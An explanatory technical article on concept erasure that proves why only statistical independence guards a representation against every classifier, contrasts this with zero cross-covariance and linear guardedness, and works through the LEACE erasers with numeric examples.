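# Why only statistical independence guards a representation against every classifier

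## Representations, protected attributes and what it means to guard one

A machine-learning model that processes text or images turns each input into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and computes its output from that vector. The vector is the model's *representation* of the input. It usually contains more information than the task needs. For example, a simple classifier can often recover a person's gender from the vector for their short biography, even if the model is only meant to predict their profession. Concept erasure is the practice of editing representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from them, while changing as little else as possible.

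X is the representation and Z is the attribute to hide, called the *protected attribute* (much of the literature calls it the concept). Both are random variables. For a randomly chosen input, X is the vector the model computes and Z is the category the input belongs to. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) sets the problem up this way, with an encoder that maps each input to a point in D-dimensional space and a labelling rule that assigns each input to one of K classes. An *eraser* maps X to an edited vector X′, and may be deterministic or add random noise.

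A *label-free eraser* takes only X as input. Its designer needs labelled examples to fit it, but can then apply it to inputs whose Z is unknown. An *oracle eraser* also takes the true Z of each item. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) derives an eraser of each kind and notes that access to the labels makes it possible to change X less. A hospital can look up the labels in its records, but there is usually nowhere to look them up for a stranger's message to a chatbot.

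### Why erase an attribute

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) traces the removal of attributes from representations back to work on fair classification. Hiring is a typical case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that carried signals of race or gender. The models showed little bias when given a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names from the résumés would not have eliminated the bias, because the models also inferred race from colleges such as Morehouse, which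 has a majority-Black enrolment.

Karvonen and Marks edited the activations, the representations inside the network. They computed each group's average activation, took the rescaled direction from one average to the other, and set every activation's position along that direction to the midpoint between the averages. The gap fell to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also reports advantages for Black and female candidates across 29 language models, and a penalty for disabled candidates.

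Success in that experiment means that one fixed model's decisions are more even. Privacy depends on what a new classifier, trained on the edited activations, could still find, and the experiment leaves that open. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe a custodian that shares vectors computed from chest radiographs instead of the images, so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The vectors can also show whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment that is not part of the authorised task. A curious hospital in the network could look up chest tubes in its own patients' records, train a classifier on those patients' vectors and run it on everyone else's.

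Erasure can also show what a model uses. Researchers have long trained small classifiers, called probes, on representations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits work from 2016 to 2019 with producing a rich catalogue of what activations contain. But a probe that finds parts of speech in some layer does not show that the model relies on them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting the property and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words, which would show that it was using the property. They found that high probing accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

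*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the logic into four checks: the property must be present initially; removing it must lower performance; removing the same amount of random information must lower performance less; and restoring the property should bring performance close to its original level. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies a similar test to models of brain recordings, replacing one layer's activation with its erased version and running the rest of the network unchanged.

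This depends on how thorough the erasure is. If an eraser hides parts of speech only from simple probes, a deep network may still use them in a form those probes can't detect. An unchanged score is then little evidence that the network doesn't use parts of speech.

### The adversary

The adversary is anyone who holds edited vectors, knows the true Z for some of them, and trains a classifier on those pairs. He and colleagues let their attacker use models of any class. Because the adversary trains after the edit, an edit that only confuses an existing classifier gives no protection. For example, flipping the sign of every coordinate breaks the old classifier, but a newly trained one does exactly as well as the old one did before the edit.

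The adversary may have no intention of recovering the protected attribute. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider someone who erases gender from a model's vectors and then trains a sentiment classifier on them, hoping its predictions won't reveal gender. They prove that the predictions don't reveal it when the classifier is binary and comes from a restricted linear family. With more than two output classes, they construct cases where the predictions reveal the erased attribute almost completely.

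### Guardedness

A *predictor* η takes a vector and returns a prediction about Z, with one number for each category. The adversary picks η from a *predictor family* V, such as all affine functions b + Wx or all neural networks of a given size. A *loss* L(η(x), z) scores the prediction against the truth, and lower is better. Examples are squared error and cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. Belrose and colleagues assume that V contains every constant function.

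A constant predictor ignores X and returns the same answer b every time. The lowest expected loss available that way is

L_τ = inf over b of E[L(b, Z)],

which Belrose and colleagues call the *trivially attainable loss*. For a fair coin under cross-entropy, the best constant gives each side probability one half, at a cost of one bit. If the loss simply counts errors and 70% of people share the attribute, the best constant names the majority and errs 30% of the time. An adversary with 70% accuracy on that attribute has done no better than someone who never looked at the vectors.

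Now the definition. X *guards* Z with respect to a family V and a class of losses if, for every loss in the class, X maximises

inf over η in V of E[L(η(X), Z)]

among all random vectors with a finite mean. The infimum is the best the adversary can do, so a guarding X is among the worst possible data from which to predict Z.

Checking that directly would mean comparing X with every possible vector. Belrose and colleagues prove in an appendix that this is unnecessary, because X guards Z exactly when no predictor in the family does better than the best constant predictor under any loss in the class. Every predictor is constant on a vector that is always zero, so the adversary's best loss there is the trivially attainable loss, and a guarding X must hold the adversary to at least that. In the other direction, the family contains the constant predictors, so no vector can push the adversary's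 best loss above the trivially attainable loss. An X that holds the adversary to that loss therefore guards Z. The proof doesn't require linear predictors or convex losses.

Belrose and colleagues took the notion of guardedness from Ravfogel and colleagues, who had reached it through information theory. The natural way to express that nobody can predict Z from X is to require that their *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from seeing X, be zero. Ravfogel and colleagues needed a weaker condition to study linear predictors, so they used V-information, the amount by which the best predictor in V lowers cross-entropy compared with the best constant predictor. When cross-entropy is the only loss in the class, zero V-information is equivalent to guardedness. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε, so an eraser ε-guards X if the V-information stays below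 ε.

### Guarded against whom, and by what score

Calling a representation guarded is meaningful only if we specify the family of classifiers and the losses, because changing either can leave the representation unguarded.

Whether a representation guards Z depends on the family of classifiers considered. Suppose a point is equally likely to be at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) or (1, −1), and let Z be 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The average point is the origin for both values of Z, and no affine predictor beats a constant under any convex loss (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points). But the sign of the product of the coordinates always gives Z. Ravfogel and colleagues build their counterexample on four clusters in the four quadrants. An ordinary classifier that sorts points by quadrant is linear up to its last step, and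 its output reveals Z.

Some erasers guard against a richer family of classifiers by mapping X into a larger space of nonlinear features and erasing linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops linear adversaries in that space, but not adversaries that look for nonlinear patterns in the same features.

The loss matters just as much. Let Z be a fair coin. When Z = 0, X is always 0. When Z = 1, X is 1 with probability 3/4 and −3 with probability 1/4, so its mean is also 0. Under squared error or cross-entropy, no affine predictor beats a constant. But an adversary may instead want to minimize the number of errors, which is not a convex loss. The rule "predict 1 if X exceeds 1/2" applies a cut-off to a linear function, and it is right 7 times in 8, while the best constant is right half the time.

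He and colleagues give a related warning about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Even when the group means are equal, a linear score can have an AUROC other than one half. In the example just given, X itself has an AUROC of 3/4.

### Independence and cross-covariance

X and Z are *independent* when X has the same distribution whatever the value of Z, that is, when

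P(X in A | Z = z) = P(X in A)

for every event A and every category z. Toss a coin and throw a die separately: each face has probability 1/6 after heads and after tails, so coin and die are independent. If the thrower re-rolls a six once after heads, a six has probability 1/36 after heads and 1/6 after tails, and they no longer are.

The *cross-covariance* of X and Z is a matrix with one covariance for each coordinate of X paired with each coordinate of Z:

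Cov(X_i, Z_j) = E[X_i Z_j] − E[X_i] E[Z_j].

A categorical Z can be written as a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the category. Belrose and colleagues show that the covariance between X_i and the jth coordinate of Z then equals P(Z = j) times the difference between the mean of X_i within category j and its overall mean. The cross-covariance matrix is therefore zero exactly when every category has the same mean vector. For example, if Z is a fair coin flip and X averages 5 after heads and 3 after tails, the overall mean is 4 and the entry for heads is ½ × (5 − 4) = ½. If X averages 4 after both heads and tails, the entry is 0, however much the two distributions differ otherwise.

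Independence implies zero cross-covariance whenever the means exist, but the converse is false. Akbari and colleagues describe cross-covariance as a measure of linear dependence that does not detect nonlinear dependence.

Neither condition is hard to meet if the representation doesn't have to stay useful. As Saillenfest notes, a map that sends every input to the same point makes X′ independent of everything, including Z, but the resulting vector is useless. The difficulty is keeping the other information in the representation. Belrose and colleagues look for the smallest edit in mean squared distance, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, look for the edited vector that retains the most information about X while staying independent of the attribute.

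### Two normals with the same mean

The running example is about the simplest case in which the two conditions differ. Z is a fair coin and X is a single number. Given Z, X is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 when Z = 0 and 2 when Z = 1.

X has mean 0 for both values of Z, so its covariance with Z is 0, but its distribution still depends on Z. X is more than 2 away from zero about 4.6% of the time when Z = 0 and about 31.7% of the time when Z = 1. If X = 3, the odds that Z = 1 are more than 14 to 1. An affine score b + wX has the same average for both values of Z, whatever b and w are, but the average of X² is 1 when Z = 0 and 4 when Z = 1.

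Actual erasure methods have the same gap. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, describe linear erasure as the restricted problem in which the adversary can use only linear predictors. Simai and colleagues report that linear methods have guarantees only against linear probes, while nonlinear methods perform better in experiments but have limited guarantees of complete removal.

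Zero cross-covariance between X and Z is the condition for guarding against affine predictors under convex losses. Independence is the condition for guarding against every *measurable classifier*, meaning any rule whose outputs have well-defined probabilities, which in practice covers any rule someone could write down. The classifiers people train, such as quadratic rules, kernel machines and small neural networks, fall between these two families, and it is much less obvious which condition each of them calls for.

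## Why guarding against every classifier means independence

If the adversary may use any measurable predictor, X guards Z exactly when X and Z are independent. Here Z is categorical and every category has positive probability. The equivalence has two halves:

- If X and Z are independent, no measurable predictor beats the best constant, whatever the loss.
- If X and Z are dependent, some measurable predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, and some predictor does so under squared error.

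So independence protects against every loss, and cross-entropy alone is enough to detect any dependence. Accuracy is not enough, as an example below shows.

### If X and Z are independent

An equivalent way to write independence is the product rule in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025):

P(X in A, Z in B) = P(X in A) · P(Z in B) for all measurable sets A and B.

When P(X in A) isn't zero, dividing by it gives P(Z in B | X in A) = P(Z in B), so learning that X is in A doesn't change the probability that Z is in B.

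At a given vector x, any predictor η returns a fixed answer, η(x). Z has the same distribution at every x, so for any loss L, the expected loss at x is E[L(η(x), Z)] with x held fixed. A constant predictor that always answers η(x) has this same expected loss, and no constant predictor can do better than the trivially attainable loss L_τ. The overall loss of η is the average of these expected losses over x, so it can't fall below L_τ either.

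The argument doesn't depend on the form of η or on L being convex, so a bigger network or an unusual loss won't help. Randomness won't help either, because fixing the outcomes of a rule's coin tosses makes it a deterministic rule, which the argument already covers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced V-information, states the cross-entropy case, that independence makes the V-information zero for every predictor family.

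### If X and Z are dependent

Now some event A and some category z satisfy P(X in A | Z = z) ≠ P(X in A). The probability of A is strictly between 0 and 1, because an event with probability 0 or 1 has the same probability within every category. By Bayes's rule, the share of category z among the vectors in A differs from its share among the vectors outside A.

The adversary needs only this one event. Let a be the probability of A, and let p, q and r be the lists of category probabilities overall, inside A and outside A. The rule is to report q when x is in A and r when it isn't. Under squared error (the sum, over categories, of the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth coded as 1 or 0), the best constant is p, and it costs 1 − Σ p_j². The rule costs a(1 − Σ q_j²) + (1 − a)(1 − Σ r_j²). Since p = aq + (1 − a)r, the saving comes to

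a(1 − a) Σ (q_j − r_j)²,

which is positive because q and r differ. Under cross-entropy the saving is H(p) − aH(q) − (1 − a)H(r), where H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j is the entropy. This is positive too, because a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average.

In the running example with two normals of standard deviations 1 and 2, let A be the range where the narrower normal has the higher density. The densities are equal when x² = (8/3) ln 2, so A is where |x| is below about 1.36. It contains 83% of the points with Z = 0 and 50% of those with Z = 1. The rule therefore assigns Z = 1 a probability of 38% inside A and 74% outside. Its squared error is 0.44, compared with 0.50 for always assigning one half, even though X and Z have zero covariance.

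The proof lets the adversary use every measurable rule because the set A could be very irregular, although much smaller families of rules can be enough.

### How much the best classifier gains

The adversary's *advantage* is L_τ minus the lowest expected loss that any measurable predictor can reach. Statisticians have studied this quantity since 1962, when DeGroot used it to define the information in an experiment.

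At a vector x, the best answer depends only on the *posterior*, the probabilities of the categories given X = x. The *prior* is their probabilities before anyone sees X. For a distribution P over the categories, let V(P) be minus the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows only that Z follows P. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, show that V is convex and that

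advantage = E[V(posterior)] − V(prior).

The posterior averages to the prior, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. So the advantage is never negative. When V is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight pieces, the advantage is zero only if the posterior equals the prior with probability one, which means X and Z are independent.

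Under cross-entropy, V is minus the entropy, and the advantage is the mutual information I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X). Xu and colleagues get the same result by letting the predictor family in V-information include every predictor. For the two normals, I(X; Z) is about 0.13 bits, so the best predictor lowers the cross-entropy from 1 bit to about 0.87.

Under squared error, the advantage is

Σ_j E[(P(Z = j | X) − P(Z = j))²],

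the mean squared distance between posterior and prior. For the two normals it is 0.08, so the lowest possible loss is 0.42. The rule with two answers reached only 0.44 because it treats x = 1.5 and x = 3 alike, while the posterior probability of Z = 1 is 54% at 1.5 and 94% at 3.

If someone splits the category Z = 1 in two by tossing an irrelevant coin, the mutual information stays at 0.13 bits, but the squared-error advantage drops from 0.08 to 0.06. Merging the two halves raises the squared-error advantage back to 0.08. Jiao and colleagues prove that, when Z has three or more categories, mutual information is (up to a constant factor) the only advantage that never rises when someone merges or relabels categories without losing information about X. This is a reason to prefer mutual information when comparing erasers across attributes with different numbers of categories.

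*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a classifier's success rates within each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. With two categories, let A be the set of vectors for which the classifier answers 1. Its balanced accuracy is

½ P(X in A | Z = 1) + ½ (1 − P(X in A | Z = 0)) = ½ + ½ [P(X in A | Z = 1) − P(X in A | Z = 0)].

A constant answer scores ½. The largest value the bracket can take is the *total variation distance* TV between the two groups' distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. The best rate is therefore

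(1 + TV)/2.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) defines total variation (TV) as the largest gap in average output that any yes-or-no test can produce. (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses a version twice as large.) The best classifier answers 1 wherever category 1 has the higher density. For the two normals, it answers 0 when |x| is below 1.36 and 1 otherwise. The probability that |x| is below 1.36 is 0.826 in category 0 and 0.503 in category 1, so TV is 0.826 − 0.503, or about 0.32, and the best rate is about 66%. Because the coin is fair, the plain accuracy is also about 66%.

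An adversary with an overall accuracy of 66% can still be nearly certain about some people. Suppose it answers 1 only when the posterior probability of Z = 1 is at least 90%, which happens when |x| is above about 2.78. It then answers 1 for about 17% of the people with Z = 1 and 0.6% of those with Z = 0. That is only one person in twelve overall, but about 97% of these answers are correct.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses (1 + TV)/2 as an upper bound on the accuracy of any adversary. Calculating this bound requires the density of the representation in each group, which nobody can compute for most neural networks. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, since a better adversary might exist. The paper therefore builds its encoders from normalising flows, which are invertible networks that let the designer calculate the output densities and hence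 the best possible adversary.

### An accuracy of 90% can hide dependence

Plain accuracy, the share of right answers, can miss dependence altogether. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, coded Z = 0, and 90% are healthy, coded Z = 1. The edited vector takes only two values, u for two thirds of the patients and v for the rest. Of the patients with u, 95% are healthy, compared with 80% of those with v. "Healthy" is the likelier answer for both groups, so no classifier beats the 90% accuracy that comes from calling everyone healthy. But a patient with v is four times as likely to be ill as a patient with u, so the vector still carries information about illness that an insurer would want.

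| Score | Best constant | Best classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 68.5% |
| Squared error | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.469 bits | 0.432 bits |

For plain accuracy, V is the probability of the most likely category, minus 1. With two categories, its graph has a corner at one half and is straight on either side. The prior of 0.9 and the posteriors of 0.8 and 0.95 are all on the same straight piece, so the average of V over the posteriors equals V at the prior, and the advantage is zero. For squared error and cross-entropy, the graph curves everywhere, so any change from the prior to the posterior gives a positive advantage. A test that reports only plain accuracy could therefore pass an eraser that leaves enough information in the vectors to move the posterior from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.95.

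Accuracy does work if the tester also varies the penalties for the two kinds of error. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* considers losses in which the penalty is c for wrongly answering 1 and 1 − c for wrongly answering 0. The best rule answers 1 when the posterior probability of Z = 1 is at least c. Setting c to one half gives plain accuracy, up to a factor of two. If c is 0.9, missing a sick patient is penalized nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Calling everyone healthy and calling everyone ill then both give an average loss of 0.09 per patient, while calling patients with u healthy and patients with v ill gives only 0.057.

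When Z has two categories and depends on X, there is always some c at which the adversary can do better than any constant answer. Because of the dependence, the posterior is above the prior for some vectors and below it for others. If c equals P(Z = 1), the two constant answers have the same expected loss, and the adversary does better by answering 1 for the vectors whose posterior is above the prior and 0 for the rest. So if the adversary can't beat a constant answer at any c, X is independent of Z.

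Cross-entropy removes the need to choose c. *Information, Divergence and Risk* presents both cross-entropy and squared error as weighted sums of these losses over all values of c between 0 and 1. Squared error weights every c equally, and cross-entropy gives c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1. In the medical example, the advantage is zero up to c = 0.8, rises to 0.033 at c = 0.9 and returns to zero at c = 0.95. Both sums include this advantage, but accuracy misses it because it uses only c = ½.

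### The same average in every group

A score f has *statistical parity* if its average is the same in every category, that is, if E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every z. *LEACE* proves that all affine scores have parity exactly when the mean of X is the same in every category. All bounded measurable scores have parity only if X and Z are independent.

If X has the same distribution in every category, then so does f(X), and its average is the same in every category. Conversely, suppose parity holds for every f. For any event A, let f be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The average of f(X) in category z is P(X in A | Z = z), so parity means that this probability equals P(X in A) for every z. Since this is true for every A, X and Z are independent by definition.

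For yes-or-no decisions, parity means that every group gets "yes" at the same rate, which the fairness literature calls *demographic parity*. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with X above 2 in the example of the two normals. Both groups have the same average X, but the employer interviews 2.3% of one group and 15.9% of the other.

With two groups, TV is the largest gap that any decision rule can produce, so no rule based on X could have a gap above 0.32 here. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reaches this limit by considering an adversary that guesses the group. If a classifier outputs "yes" for the two groups at different rates, an adversary can guess the group better than chance by copying or reversing the classifier's answers. The best adversary does at least as well, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every classifier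 built on the representation. *FARE* (2022), a paper on fair representations with provable guarantees, traces the link between fairness and the best adversary's balanced accuracy to 2015 work on the 80% rule, a test for disparate impact.

Requiring independence means accepting some error when the groups differ in what the classifier is meant to predict, because independence forces parity. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of the other are nurses, and a classifier predicts "nurse" equally often in both. Each group's error rate is at least the difference between the share predicted to be nurses and the share who are, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.30 for any such classifier. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves bounds of this kind, including for representations that are only close to independent of the group.

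### What happens to X′ later

If X′ is independent of Z, so is anything computed from X′ alone. Let T = t(X′). T is in a set B exactly when X′ is in the set of vectors that t maps into B. The probability that X′ is in that set is the same in every category, so T is independent of Z. The same holds if t adds random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to Z.

T could be a later layer of the network, a final prediction, or the output of a second model trained on the first one's predictions. So if X′ is independent of Z, a classifier's predictions cannot reveal Z, whereas the predictions of Ravfogel and colleagues' multiclass classifiers revealed an attribute that linear erasure had hidden.

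If a representation is approximately independent of the group, so are any predictions made from it. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* uses the fact that the total variation distance between two groups' predictions is never larger than the distance between their representations. The corresponding result for mutual information is the *data processing inequality*, I(t(X′); Z) ≤ I(X′; Z).

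Guardedness against only a restricted family can be lost when the representation is transformed. In the example of the two normals, an affine predictor gains nothing from X but gains from X². Xu and colleagues give encryption as a more extreme case. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with anything an analyst might predict. But if the analyst can use only ordinary language-processing models, the V-information is close to zero before decryption and higher afterwards.

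The guarantee covers only what can be inferred about Z from X′ alone. Let Z and C be independent fair coin flips, and let X′ be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. X′ and C are each independent of Z, but anyone who has both can work out Z. An erased vector may therefore give no protection if the model also receives the original text, or if the adversary knows something else about the person.

### Is independence too much to ask?

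Independence is stricter than protection against real adversaries, who can't run every measurable classifier. Belrose and colleagues note in *LEACE* that X could in principle contain Z in encrypted form, which would be intractable to decode under standard assumptions about computation. Such an X could have the maximum possible mutual information with Z and still be useless to an adversary without the key.

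One reason to require full independence is that any weaker condition relies on a guess about what adversaries can compute, now and later. If the key leaks, every vector that people have already shared becomes readable, and nobody can erase those copies. Relaxing the condition may also help less than it seems to, because guarding against families far smaller than the set of all measurable classifiers already requires full independence.

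### How recent papers state the target

Recent papers on nonlinear erasure express independence in different mathematical terms. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited vector and the concept Z. Its erasers are label-free. It assumes that representations take finitely many values, and justifies this for word embeddings by noting that English has finitely many words. It also defines a relaxed form of erasure that allows some mutual information with Z in order to keep more information about X.

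Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, start from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest transport cost. Their ideal eraser is an oracle eraser, which uses a separate map for each category to send all the categories to one common distribution. The designer chooses the maps and the common distribution together to keep the average transport cost down. Quirke and Belrose observe that an exact solution would eliminate all mutual information between X′ and Z, so even unrestricted nonlinear adversaries would do no better than chance. This follows from the first half of the equivalence, since X′ would have the same distribution whatever the value of Z.

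Akbari and colleagues aim for independence itself and measure the distance from it with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. An adversary looks for a function f of the edited vector and a function g of the attribute with the largest possible covariance, and the designer looks for an eraser that holds this covariance to zero. HSIC sums the squared strengths of all such relationships. If the functions come from *characteristic* kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the edited vector and the attribute are independent. A kernel is a similarity function, and it is characteristic if its average over a distribution uniquely determines that distribution. Akbari and colleagues restrict the search to smooth functions because, with a finite sample, an unrestricted search could find an f and g that vary together by chance even when the two variables are independent.

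## Zero cross-covariance, the weaker condition that stops linear predictors

If the adversary may use only affine predictors, an eraser has to match the averages of the categories and nothing else about them. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent whenever X has a finite mean and every category of Z has positive probability:

- X linearly guards Z, so no affine predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss.
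- Every category has the same mean vector: E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every z.
- The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, whose entries are Cov(X_i, Z_j), is zero.
- Every affine predictor has the same average output in every category.

For a categorical Z, zero cross-covariance is equivalent to the representation x having the same mean in every category. An affine predictor's average output in a category equals its output at the category's mean, so if the means are equal, every affine predictor has the same average output in every category. The converse also holds, because the predictor that returns x unchanged is affine and its average output in each category is that category's mean.

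### From equal means to guardedness and back

Suppose every category has mean E[X]. Let η(x) = b + Wx be any affine predictor and L any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, within category z

E[L(η(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = z], z) = L(b + W E[X], z).

The equality holds because η is affine and the category's mean is E[X]. Averaged over the categories, the right-hand side is the expected loss of the constant predictor b + W E[X]. No constant predictor does better than the trivially attainable loss L_τ, so η doesn't either.

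In the running example of two normals with mean 0, one linear rule gives Z = 1 the score 0.5 + 0.1x and Z = 0 the score 0.5 − 0.1x. Its squared error is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for always giving both a score of 0.5. Because x averages 0 whichever value Z takes, the average scores are the same in both cases, and varying them with x only adds error.

We can prove the converse using cross-entropy loss, with a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. At the best constant predictor, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights for category j is −Cov(X, Z_j). If that covariance isn't zero, some small change to the weights lowers the loss below L_τ, so X does not guard Z.

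The converse requires an assumption only about cross-entropy, so an affine adversary that gains nothing under cross-entropy also gains nothing under any other convex loss. When Z is continuous, such as age, Belrose and colleagues restrict the claim to squared error.

Designers have to estimate the means from data, and an eraser makes them equal only in the sample used to fit it. Auditors commonly test an eraser by fitting a linear probe. He and colleagues point out that if the probe is fitted to that same sample, optimally under a strictly convex loss, it must output a constant. Its AUROC is then exactly 0.5 by construction, which is no evidence about new data.

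### The number of equations

For a representation with d coordinates and a label with k categories, zero cross-covariance is a set of d × k equations about averages. The base version of the language model BERT computes vectors with 768 coordinates, so hiding 18 parts of speech from affine predictors means satisfying 13,824 equations. Some of these are redundant, because the k covariances for each coordinate add up to zero.

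Independence means that Cov(1_A(X), Z_j) = 0 for every event A and every j, where 1_A(X) is 1 if X is in A and 0 otherwise. Linear guardedness requires zero covariance only for the d coordinates of X. Even when X is a single number, independence requires P(X ≤ t) to be the same in every category for every threshold t. In the running example, the one covariance equation holds, but P(X ≤ t) differs between the two groups at every t except 0.

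*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that can be confused when a representation is called "guarded". Zero covariance in a sample describes that sample's averages. Whether one fitted classifier fails depends on its training objective and its data. The failure of every affine classifier is a stronger property, and independence is stronger still.

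### Why this condition yields a formula

We can treat every random variable with finite variance as a vector, with E[(U − V)²] as the squared distance between U and V. Two variables with mean zero are then perpendicular when their covariance is zero. The designer wants the edited coordinate X′_i that is closest to X_i among all variables that have zero covariance with every Z_j.

This constraint is linear in the edited variable:

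Cov(aU + bV, Z_j) = a Cov(U, Z_j) + b Cov(V, Z_j).

Any linear combination of permitted variables is also permitted, so the permitted variables form a linear subspace. The subspace is closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of permitted variables is also permitted, because a small change in a variable changes its covariance with Z_j only slightly.

Any given vector has exactly one nearest point in a closed subspace, its orthogonal projection. To find it, the designer subtracts from X_i the part that lies along the centred Z_j, which is the part that a least-squares regression of X_i on Z explains. Each coordinate is a separate problem, so the solution stays the same if the designer gives errors in some coordinates more weight than errors in others. Variables independent of Z don't form a linear subspace, so this argument gives no formula for independence.

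### Three erasers

A label-free deterministic eraser can produce only functions of X, and an affine one can produce only affine functions of X. Both sets are also closed linear subspaces, so the designer can project within them.

Let S be the best least-squares prediction of Z available in the collection. For every X′ in the collection, Cov(X′, Z) = Cov(X′, S), so S can take the place of Z in the constraint. The nearest permitted variable is then

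X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_SS⁺ (S − E[S]).

Here Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of S, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. Three choices of S give three erasers:

| Eraser | What it sees | What it may output | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | X | Affine functions of X | Best affine prediction of Z from X |
| Free Form LEACE | X | Any function of X | E[Z given X] |
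| Oracle LEACE | X and Z | Any random variable | Z itself |

*Oracle LEACE.* With S = Z, the formula becomes

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

the residual from regressing X on Z, shifted so that the overall mean doesn't change. The regression predicts the representation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. For a categorical Z, the edit slides each category, without changing its shape, until its mean reaches the overall mean. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives the two-category case as X′ = X + (P(Z = 1) − Z)δ, where δ is the difference between the two means. If the categories are equally common, each moves half of the way towards the other.

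*Free Form LEACE.* For a categorical Z, E[Z | X] is the list of posterior probabilities f(X), and

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺ (f(X) − E[Z]).

EleutherAI calls finding f a non-trivial problem in high dimensions and suggests training a neural network to estimate it if enough data is available. If the estimate is poor, the edited vector may keep some covariance with Z.

*LEACE.* The best affine prediction of Z depends only on means and covariances, which a program can compute in one pass over the data. Belrose and colleagues write the eraser as

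r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]), where W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺.

W whitens the data, transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the directions in which the whitened data covaries with Z. If Z has two categories, there is at most one such direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

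Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between coordinates. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, X₁ and Z are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z. Without whitening, the nearest orthogonal projection that removes this covariance sets X₂ to 0, with a mean squared edit of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁, which is independent of Z and a fair estimate of X₂, so the mean squared edit is 1.

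A common way to suppress a behaviour in a language model is to delete the part of each activation that lies along the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this deletion is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are already white.

### The three erasers on one example

Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Z is 1 with probability 80% if X is odd and 20% if X is even. The mean of X is 1.2 when Z = 0 and 1.8 when Z = 1.

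| Eraser | Edited value | Mean squared edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | Always 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Free Form LEACE | 0.5 if X is 0 or 1, and 2.5 if X is 2 or 3 | 0.25 |
| Oracle LEACE | X + 0.3 if Z = 0, and X − 0.3 if Z = 1 | 0.09 |

LEACE has to send every point to 1.5, because an affine map of a single number makes the two means equal only if its slope is zero. Free Form LEACE can map odd and even values differently, so its output still shows whether X was in the lower or upper half. In this example that output is also independent of Z, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

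Oracle LEACE makes the smallest edit, but the edited value completely determines Z. That value is 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 or 3.3 when Z = 0, and −0.3, 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 when Z = 1. The edit therefore raises a nonlinear adversary's accuracy from 80% to 100%, although no affine predictor can beat a constant under a convex loss.

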